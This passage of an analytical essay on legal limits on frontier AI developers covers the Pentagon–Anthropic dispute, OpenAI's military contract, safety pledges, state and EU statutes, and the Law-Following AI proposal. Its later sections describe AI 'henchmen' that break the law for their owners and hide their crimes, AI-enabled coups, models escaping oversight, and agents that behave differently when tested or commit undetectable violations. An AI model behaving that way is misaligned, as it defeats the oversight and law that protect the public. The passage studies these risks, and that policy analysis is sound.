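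Under the two rulings, the Pentagon can remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies can still buy it. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case it had lost, and on November 18 the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the request was still pending. Morse thought the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

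The surviving designation did not cripple Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion on November 19 in the largest stock market debut ever, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. The company says the exclusion has cost it billions in lost business. Hegseth's original order would have hurt far more. Anthropic could have lost every customer that also sold to the military, and it feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. Lin's preliminary injunction blocked that order within a month.

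### Executive discretion and the rule of law

One can object that neither episode was legal enforcement, because the government did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a contract or a statute. Officials objected to a negotiating position in February and a safety risk in June, and they used broad national security powers to get their way.

Kahn reports that some people in the industry saw the June directive as further punishment of Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the directive was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "cartoonish" either way. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic to Anthropic, arguing that the company had described Mythos as too dangerous to release broadly and the government had taken it at its word.

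Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It wants that power to come from a statute with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts, and it said the June directive met none of these conditions.

However, courts review national security powers too. Lin wrote that invoking national security "is not a blank check" for punishing critics, and she issued her first order 17 days after Anthropic sued. The government appealed that order but did not ask for an emergency stay. Even the Washington court, which sided with the Pentagon, examined whether Hegseth had exceeded his authority. It decided the case in 200 days, much faster than the antitrust courts.

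This reply works better for the Pentagon dispute than for the export directive. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days, so even a lawsuit as quick as the one in San Francisco would have produced its first order only about a day earlier. Anthropic negotiated instead, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the directive was lawful. Judges may also hesitate to interfere during a crisis. When the Washington court refused to suspend the designation in April, it compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

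Judicial review can also protect a developer that deserves to be restrained. DevCo could use Lin's reasoning to demand notice and a chance to respond before the government acted against it, unless officials could show that the matter was too urgent to wait. That drawback is acceptable because these requirements help prevent abuse, but DevCo would gain much more from delay than Anthropic did.

Discretion creates a more basic problem for DevCo's charity and customers. They can sue over a broken contract, but they have no right to make the Commerce Department issue a directive, because officials are free to decide not to act against a developer.

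### OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" but said the contract still set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI was trying to bind the state, and Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the attempt probably failed. Their analysis, written on March 2, addresses the language OpenAI had published by then.

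The contract bars the Pentagon from letting OpenAI's system independently direct autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also mentions a January 2023 Pentagon directive that requires testing of autonomous systems. OpenAI said publicly that these standards would still apply if the law or the policy changed. Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, said OpenAI had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

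Howard and Versweyveld's simplest argument is that the ban on directing weapons, as worded, applies only where some rule already requires human control. The ban would therefore lapse if the Pentagon repealed its policy and no other rule required human control. They read the sentence about the 2023 directive as a description of Pentagon policy, not a promise to keep following it. The AGI clause had a similar weakness, because OpenAI alone could decide when the clause's condition was met. With the weapons ban, the Pentagon can change the condition by rewriting its own policy.

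Howard and Versweyveld also rely on several Supreme Court cases, two of which they see as close parallels to OpenAI's contract. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a railway had settled a couple's injury claim by giving them free passes for life. Congress later banned free passes, and the Court refused to enforce the contract. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had promised to comply with all applicable statutes, and the Court took this to include statutes that Congress passed later. Parties who want their contract governed by the law as it stood at signing normally include an explicit "freezing clause". The published text of OpenAI's contract contains none, and Howard and Versweyveld doubt that such a clause would bind the US government anyway.

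The argument from the wording is persuasive, but the argument from *Mottley* is weaker. In that case, Congress had made it illegal for the railway to keep its promise. If the Pentagon merely dropped its requirement of human control, it could still legally honour a stricter promise to OpenAI. Anthropic's earlier terms had been stricter than the law for two years. A developer can therefore limit a government customer by stating the limit outright, without reference to law or policy. OpenAI's best counterargument is that the contract gives the date of the 2023 directive, which would be odd if the parties meant whatever version was in force later.

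Even a well-written limit would be hard to enforce. Most military uses of AI are secret, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer may not be able to see what the Pentagon does with its model. Even if OpenAI proved a breach, a judge would be very reluctant to interfere with a military operation. The government can owe damages for breaking its contracts, as it did in *Winstar*, but money would do little for anyone harmed by an autonomous weapon.

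### A government that needs the developer

The administration was willing to punish a company whose technology it was using in wartime. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after its talks with Anthropic had collapsed. This suggests that a government can act against a company even while depending on it to some degree.

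But the government protected its own access to Anthropic's models at almost every step. Hegseth gave the military up to six months to replace Claude and told Anthropic to keep supplying it in the meantime. In April, while the government was defending the blacklisting in court, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency had begun to use it, according to news reports cited by Lin. When the Commerce Department began to relax its June directive, government organisations got Mythos 5 back first.

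The Pentagon could also do without Anthropic. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI replaced Anthropic almost immediately. If Anthropic had held a decisive lead, no other supplier could have offered an equally good model, and giving up Claude would have weakened the armed forces. Hegseth might then have accepted the two limits.

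He might also have carried out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act. Under the Act, the government could try to make a developer hand over its best existing model, and an outsider can check the delivery of a finished product more easily than years of service. The developer could not switch off a copy running on the Pentagon's own systems, since Anthropic can't access or alter Claude there. But that copy wouldn't improve. If progress were fast, the government would soon need the next model, and an order to keep inventing better ones would be nearly impossible to supervise. The government might prefer to buy part or all of the company.

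A dependent government would therefore probably still act to secure its own supply. It would have much less reason to help DevCo's charity collect its money, or to make DevCo sell its best model to the companies DevCo was driving out of business. In 2026, when the government could still choose among several developers, it used its powers over Anthropic to protect military and security interests. As a side effect, Anthropic's customers lost access to their best model for 19 days.

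## Safety pledges and statutes with fines

The Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic because the United States had no federal statute for stopping a dangerous AI model. Since 2024, the EU and three American states have passed laws written for the most capable models. Developers have also made public promises about safety, some far more demanding than any of these laws, but it is hard to find anyone who can enforce the promises.

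### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter warns that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. OpenAI therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

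OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later presented this promise and the cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure that gave the company good incentives. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025. In April 2026 it published new principles that omitted the promise to stop and assist (Euronews, 2026), although the Charter was still on its website in June. Altman wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology broadly.

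A rival that wanted the help promised in OpenAI's Charter would struggle to get a court to order it. The rival paid nothing for the promise, and the Charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements" that OpenAI would still have to negotiate. OpenAI would also decide whether the rival was value-aligned. California's and Delaware's attorneys general have a better claim because of their agreements with OpenAI, but they would have to rely on the same vague wording.

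The promise also does not restrain OpenAI when OpenAI is ahead, because it applies only when another developer is about to win. Keeping it would increase that developer's lead, since OpenAI's researchers and chips would be working for the leader. That may be good for safety, because the leader could slow down without fear that OpenAI would overtake it, but it would leave one developer with even more power.

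### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

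Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Second, politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

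The new policy also argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023, when it made the pledge. Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Anthropic replied in effect that the policy had always been a "living document".

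Nobody outside Anthropic had to agree to the change, whereas Microsoft could demand something in return when OpenAI wanted to amend their contract. Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer can propose a new policy, and the board can approve it after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

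The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps a pledge for when Anthropic has a large lead. The pledge applies if Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and would delay development and deployment as needed to get it. The delay can end once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

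This pledge follows from Anthropic's reasons for dropping the general one, because a company that is clearly ahead can't say that pausing would let a less careful developer win. It is also unusual in becoming stricter as a developer's lead grows. But Anthropic judges for itself how large its lead is and whether its model is "highly capable", which means roughly that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that automated research had doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026, admitting that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". The pledge also concerns catastrophes, so once Anthropic had a convincing safety argument, it could keep the model for itself and compete with its customers.

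### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight: technical controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The companies are also supposed to keep their models from breaking into computer systems. The accord names no common auditor or testing method.

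Trump called the AI companies' safety accord "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord's text suggests that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time".

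The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and that they "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the end of January 2027. The promise to hire an auditor is more useful than most because anyone can check whether a company has kept it. But if a company missed the deadline, the government could only criticize it or use some other power against it.

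### When a broken promise is deception

A public promise can have legal force even without a contract if it misleads people who buy the company's products or shares. The FTC can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It acted against Everalbum, the photo app that had to delete its face-recognition models. Everalbum had told users it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on and would delete their photos when they closed their accounts. The FTC said both statements were untrue.

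Everalbum's statements described what its product did. A promise about future conduct is harder to use in a deception case, because a promise made sincerely isn't a lie, even if the company later changes its mind. The FTC would have its strongest case against a developer that said it was testing every model when it wasn't, or that kept advertising a pledge it had privately abandoned. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its pause pledge, so customers who signed up afterwards can hardly say the pledge misled them. It also now calls the goals in its safety plans "nonbinding but publicly-declared", which would make a deception claim over a missed goal even harder.

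The FTC usually can't collect a fine for a company's first deception under the agency's general statute. Instead, it obtains an order, and the company pays a penalty if it later violates the order.

Investors can claim damages if a company knowingly or recklessly misstated an important fact and they lost money when the truth came out. Claims over the documents for a public share sale can be easier to win because buyers often don't have to prove intent. These rules matter more now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. But courts often treat general statements of good intent as too vague to mislead an investor. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had deceived shareholders by promoting its code of ethics while its chief executive was violating it. The court reasoned that the code was a statement of aspirations.

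A shareholder lawsuit also requires investors to have lost money. Suppose DevCo tells its shareholders that it will never use a model internally before outside experts have tested it, then breaks that promise and takes over three industries. Its share price would probably rise. Its competitors and perhaps the public would be worse off, but neither could bring a shareholder lawsuit.

### Four statutes

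A statute doesn't need a deceived customer. The table compares the four laws that apply most directly to leading developers.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
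| Start | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| Internal use | Largely exempt | Covered for catastrophic risk | Covered for catastrophic risk | Covered for catastrophic risk |

The EU requires every developer that sells a general-purpose model there to document it and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can demand information and get access to a model to evaluate it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, restrict sales of the model or recall it. A developer may instead volunteer its own safety measures, which the Commission can then make binding.

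California's law mainly requires disclosure. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish and follow a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general enforces the penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

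The duty to follow the framework matters most here because it lets the state sue a developer for breaking promises it wrote itself. The developer still chooses which promises to put in the framework, and it can rewrite them as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic covers these laws in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and says its Responsible Scaling Policy isn't meant to cover every legal obligation. So the pledge about having a large lead may be unenforceable in California if it appears only in the policy.

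New York's law, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's. The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, does too, but adds an annual independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists its penalties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the requirements for disclosures to the state and whistleblower protection take effect first, and those for frameworks and audits follow a year later.

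By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have paid a fine under any of the four laws. That is weak evidence of how well they work, since two had not yet taken effect and the Commission had gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only four months earlier.

### What a fine costs

The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, equals about 11 days of turnover. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion. At that rate, a company's revenue would equal each maximum penalty after the following time.

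| Penalty | Amount | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| State penalty for a first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York or Illinois penalty for a later violation | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| EU fine of 3% | $1.95 billion | 11 days |

California's maximum applies to each violation, but the state would have to prove 1,950 violations to match the EU fine. An early version of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, but even that would be less than 90 minutes of revenue.

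The faster a developer grows, the smaller the EU fine is relative to its current revenue, because the Commission calculates the fine from the previous year's turnover. If DevCo's revenue has grown tenfold since then, the maximum fine is 0.3% of what it now earns in a year, or about 26 hours of revenue. A company with a decisive lead might be growing that quickly, so the fine would be smallest relative to its resources when it had the most to gain from breaking the rules.

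Losing a market can cost a developer much more than a fine. If a developer earns 20% of its revenue in the EU and the Commission makes it stop selling there, the lost sales exceed the maximum fine after about 55 days and keep growing until the developer complies. Anthropic's quick settlement with the Commerce Department suggests that this kind of pressure works on a company that wants to sell.

A ban works less well on DevCo, which has never sold its best model. If the Commission banned the older model that DevCo does sell, European companies that depend on it would find no equally good replacement, while DevCo would keep using the better one. The Commission might then decide that the ban hurt Europe more than it hurt DevCo.

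### Models used only inside the company

The EU law mostly applies once a developer puts a model on the EU market. According to its preamble, the duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are "not essential for providing a product or a service to third parties" and do not affect people's rights. This exemption might not apply if DevCo uses its best model to write software that it sells in Europe, because the Commission could argue that the model is essential to the product. DevCo would answer that its customers buy the software and never use the model. No court appears to have decided the point.

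The state laws go further. California requires a developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model escapes human oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state. New York has similar rules. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois requires large developers to send such summaries every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule. The state would therefore have some chance of learning about a powerful model that DevCo had never released.

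The public might not learn about DevCo's internal models. California's legislature removed internal models from the public disclosure rules, so the summaries are confidential. The detailed public report is due only when a developer releases a model, which DevCo never does. Anthropic goes further in its own policy, promising to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose much greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by the AI itself, than the models it has already analysed. But Anthropic can change that promise, like the rest of the policy.

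None of these laws would stop DevCo from using its best model to take over its customers' industries, because they deal with catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's bill defines this as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. California uses almost the same thresholds, and the California State Assembly lists an exemption for risks of a loss in "the value of equity". If competition from DevCo wiped $100 billion off the value of software companies' shares, that loss wouldn't count as catastrophic.

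### Leaving instead of complying

A developer that dislikes a law can stop doing business where it applies. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal AI model in the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. When Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users. It returned about four weeks later with changes to its privacy information and settings. OpenAI had strong competitors by then and presumably didn't want to lose a country of almost 60 million people to them.

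A developer with a decisive lead would lose less by leaving the EU. Its customers couldn't switch to an equally good model, so they would still want its model when it returned. Many would blame the regulator for its absence. If the developer also earned most of its money from its own businesses elsewhere, it could wait. The EU could still fine it for earlier violations, but would have difficulty collecting the money if the developer had moved its assets out. European authorities had similar trouble collecting fines from Clearview.

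Leaving an American state is harder. California, New York and Illinois produce about a quarter of US output, and their rules are so similar that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks they have in effect set a national standard. To escape California's courts completely, a developer would also have to move its offices and staff out of the state. OpenAI could not easily do this because it has agreed to keep its headquarters there.

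A developer may find it easier to get rid of the law. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the US Justice Department sued to stop it. The state replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC says the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements.

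Congress could also override the state laws. As introduced in July 2026, the House's FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors released an outline in November that would let stronger state laws survive. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. So the industry has not gotten its way in Congress, at least while no developer has a decisive lead and voters in every state can see several companies competing.

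### How disclosure helps later cases

The best defence of these laws is that they make other lawsuits easier. *California SB 53* (2025) says that it is meant to create more transparency, and that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care". Regulators and claimants can't challenge careless conduct they don't know about. For example, a charity suing under a Windfall Clause might have to prove that the developer had a very capable model years before the profits appeared. Dated risk assessments could help if a court made the developer hand them over.

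According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Illinois law requires independent audits every year. An outside auditor who has seen a developer's records can later contradict the developer. The main weakness is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who wants to keep a client may avoid difficult questions, especially if few companies need audits.

Employees may be better witnesses because they see what happens between audits. California bars retaliation against employees who work on serious safety risks and report a danger or a violation, although the legislature removed contractors from the bill. Anthropic promises to share its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, who would know if the public version was misleading. Until July 2026, it had promised to share the full reports with all staff who had regular security clearance.

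A developer could refuse to disclose anything and pay the $1 million fine, which is small compared with a model worth billions. But lying carries a greater risk than the fine, because the same lie may also deceive investors, whose damages have no such limit. A developer that sells shares to the public therefore has to keep its reports to the state consistent with what it tells the market. A private company with few outside investors faces less of this risk.

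Disclosure also takes time to become useful. Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028, and its first public report on safety incidents, with company names removed, is due in 2029. Even a complete record would help only claimants with a legal right to enforce.

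## AI systems designed to obey the law

Employees can report wrongdoing only if they know about it. If a developer gives most of its work to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, few employees may know what the company is doing. To address this, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law require agents, at least where the stakes are high, to refuse to break the law even when their owner orders it.

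### How employees constrain a company

Suppose DevCo's managers decide to hide profits from the charity. Somebody has to falsify the accounts, and somebody else has to answer the auditor's questions. Either of them might refuse or tell a regulator. They have good legal reason to, because employees don't have to obey unlawful instructions and can't escape liability by blaming the boss. Directors who deliberately make a company break the law also violate their own duty to the company.

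Employees often fail to provide this check. Apple's many employees did not stop it from producing what a judge called a "sham" report to justify its 27% fee. OpenAI's employees used their power against the charity's directors, helping to bring back Sam Altman after the directors had dismissed him. But a plan is still much riskier if it needs a hundred people to keep quiet rather than three.

O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that serve their owner loyally and break the law whenever this would benefit the owner. A henchman would be careful, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because getting caught would hurt the business. But it would have no fear of prison and no reason to testify in exchange for a lighter sentence, and its owner might be able to erase its memory. It might also hide its crimes from its owner, who could then truthfully deny knowing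 about them.

Replacing people with AI systems can also leave a victim with nobody to sue. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner can't sue it, because it isn't a legal person. The staff didn't know the note was false, and some states are immune from such lawsuits. Victims of DevCo could still sue the company, which has no such immunity, but would find it harder to prove that a particular manager was responsible.

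### Coups and the officials who enforce judgments

O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about governments. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. AI agents that obey every order would remove this obstacle. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the wider danger that a small group could use AI to seize power. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue that a government should verify that agents will disobey illegal orders before giving them any of its power.

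A leading developer could be part of the small group or supply the agents. Even without a coup, its agents could weaken the last step in enforcement, which is carrying out judgments. If the government had replaced the officials who do this with DevCo's agents, it would be relying on DevCo's product to enforce the law against DevCo.

### Which laws, and how strictly

O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which covers wrongful harm. They don't want agents to obey every law to the letter, and they leave the exact list of priority laws open. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

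A critic of O'Keefe's 2022 post *Law-Following AI 1* argued that such a list would add little, because an AI that follows human preferences will obey any obviously good law anyway. O'Keefe replied that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than among agents that ignored it. The critic's argument also depends on whose preferences the AI follows, and DevCo's agents would follow DevCo's preferences.

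However, even agents that always obeyed the law would help DevCo withhold its best model and outcompete its customers, because both are usually legal. The proposal can make existing rules more effective but doesn't create new ones.

Agents also need a way to handle unsettled law. An agent that relied on its own legal reasoning might reach a bizarre conclusion and act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer that the agent predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to ignore the chance of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. It should presumably also ignore the chance that nobody will sue. Otherwise DevCo's agents could treat almost anything as lawful, since the company's victims often can't detect a violation or afford a lawsuit.

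This method has limits, because some legal questions, especially about government, never reach a court. O'Keefe and colleagues would also let agents take some legal risks, partly because nobody expects perfect compliance from people. In Apple's case, an agent could honestly have been unsure whether the judge's order prohibited the 27% fee, but it could hardly have doubted that writing a sham report to defend the fee was prohibited. Law-following agents would therefore probably prevent cover-ups more often than they would prevent aggressive interpretations of the law.

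When an owner orders a clear violation, the agent should refuse that order but otherwise remain loyal. This replaces only part of how employees constrain an owner, because an employee can also go to the authorities. DevCo could get around a refusal by giving the task to a person or another model, or by splitting it into steps that each look harmless. An agent that reported its owner would be harder to get around, but it might report innocent people by mistake, and few companies would trust it with their secrets.

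### Agents and broken contracts

The Windfall Clause and OpenAI's deal with Microsoft are contracts, so it matters whether a law-following agent would refuse to break one. O'Keefe and colleagues count breach of contract as a violation of law and note that law-following agents could make contracts cheaper to enforce, but they don't include contract law among their priorities.

Some lawyers don't consider it wrongful to break a contract. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that a duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you don't. On this view, an AI agent could help DevCo break a contract and still follow the law, as long as DevCo paid the damages.

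AI models disagree about this as much as lawyers do. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, an article by Rizner published by Vanderbilt Law School, describes an experiment he ran with Matthew Krzus. They collected 158,388 decisions from five models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model had to advise whether to break a contract when a more profitable opportunity came up and expectation damages would fully compensate the other side. The table gives Rizner's results for three of the models.

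| Model | Recommended breach | Change when told to act as the client's attorney | Change when the contract fixed the damages in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | None | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | −21.0 points | +19.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.9% | +24.4 points | +18.1 points |

All five models correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001, so their answers probably differed over whether breaking a contract is acceptable. The instruction to act as an attorney moved Claude and Gemini in opposite directions. Adding these changes to the baseline figures would put Claude at roughly 28% and Gemini at roughly 50%, much closer together than before.

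A clause that fixed the damages in advance made breach more likely by an average of 8.9 points. Earlier experiments found a similar effect in people, who seem to treat such a clause as permission to break the contract and pay. Stating a price for default in a Windfall Clause might therefore encourage default.

The study is weak evidence of what an agent inside DevCo would do. Recommending a breach in a test is different from carrying one out, and a model that gives cautious advice might still follow a direct order. The test also assumed that damages would fully compensate the other side, which they often can't do when the developer has a decisive lead. A model that always recommended breach under that assumption might not always recommend it otherwise. The three models in the table date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. Rizner works on AI products for the legal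 software company Filevine, which published the underlying working paper.

Newer tests come closer to measuring conduct. *Superintelligence and Law* describes benchmarks, then unpublished, from the laboratory of its author, Noam Kolt. They test whether agents commit insider trading, produce deceptive marketing or violate copyright. In some cases, telling an agent to comply with the relevant law made it more compliant. However, DevCo would write its own agents' instructions and could omit that one.

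Refusal also works poorly when the violation is a failure to act. DevCo can default on its promise to the charity by not sending the money, and an agent can't prevent this by refusing to act. It would have to make the payment against DevCo's orders. *Superintelligence and Law* does include positive legal duties among those agents should fulfil. But DevCo is unlikely to give control of its bank accounts to an agent that might transfer hundreds of billions of dollars based on its own reading of a contract. It's more realistic to expect an agent to refuse to falsify the profit figures. The charity would still have to sue, but it could calculate what DevCo owed.

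### Checking the agents inside a company

O'Keefe and colleagues would use lawsuits and fines against people who use AI henchmen, meaning agents that will break the law for them, but they don't think these penalties are enough. Violations and the cause of a harm can be hard to prove, violations can also be hard to detect, and some companies can put their assets out of a court's reach. Legal immunities also protect governments and their officials. In the most dangerous settings, they want every agent to pass a test of how well it follows the law before anyone deploys it. They are most confident about requiring this test for government agents and unsure about requiring it for private companies, because licensing could slow innovation and limit personal freedom. A milder rule would make developers disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents do so.

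A rule that covers only deployment could miss DevCo's best agents, because DevCo keeps them to itself and O'Keefe and colleagues use "deploying" to mean, roughly, making an agent available to others. The rule would also have to cover developing, possessing or using an agent, all of which they list as possible targets for regulation. Outside auditors, whom Illinois will require for catastrophic risk, could then test the agents that do the company's work.

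Chips might be another way to reach internal agents. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest chips that won't run agents without a certificate, much as iPhone hardware lets Apple control which apps people can install. This could work on a developer that buys its chips from others, but only if it started before the developer stockpiled unrestricted ones.

They also suggest that government agents should refuse to do business with agents that can't prove they follow the law. This would put pressure on an ordinary company, but much less on one whose products the government couldn't replace.

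### Whether a developer would build them

DevCo trains its own agents, so it could train them to obey it without question. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that some customers would want such agents too, since every legal limit is in effect "a tax on the principal's goals". A developer could sell law-following agents and keep an unrestricted version for itself, much as Anthropic gave Fable 5 more safeguards than Mythos 5.

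The best reply is that a legal duty would make it illegal to build or use the unrestricted version. As long as people help train models, some of them would know about the violation and could report it. Detecting thousands of separate crimes by agents afterward would be much harder. But this reply depends on employees being there to report violations, a check that automation threatens, so such a rule would need to take effect before AI agents also did most of the training.

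O'Keefe and colleagues report that leading AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. However, *Superintelligence and Law* points out that obeying the law isn't one of the "hard constraints" in the constitution Anthropic wrote to guide the behaviour of its model, Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI constitutions could in principle all start with a section that overrides everything else. *Superintelligence and Law* suggests that this section could be about the law.

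A developer that sincerely tried to build law-abiding AI might still fail. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods don't guarantee that advanced agents will follow a particular set of rules. Models also often recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, and a very capable agent might avoid obvious violations while committing ones that people can't detect. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether such agents are technically feasible and what legal status they would need. One possible answer is to have trusted AI systems check the others, but somebody would have to establish that the checkers were trustworthy.

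### Unjust laws and weak penalties

The benefit of designing AI systems to obey the law depends on how good the law is. A developer with a decisive lead could lobby for rules that suited it, and these systems would then carry out those rules more faithfully than people would.

O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the alternative to designing agents to obey the law is usually worse, because the developer would choose the agents' values itself. In 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, which added to concern that AI companies were building their employees' politics into their products. Laws at least come from elected legislatures, and courts can settle disputes about what the laws mean. This argument is good, but it is less convincing once the developer has captured the legislature, although agents that refused to bribe or threaten lawmakers would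 make some kinds of capture harder.

The proposal could also give judges too much power. If every agent followed the latest ruling, one judge with unusual views could change the behaviour of millions of agents overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of randomly selected judges could decide such cases first.

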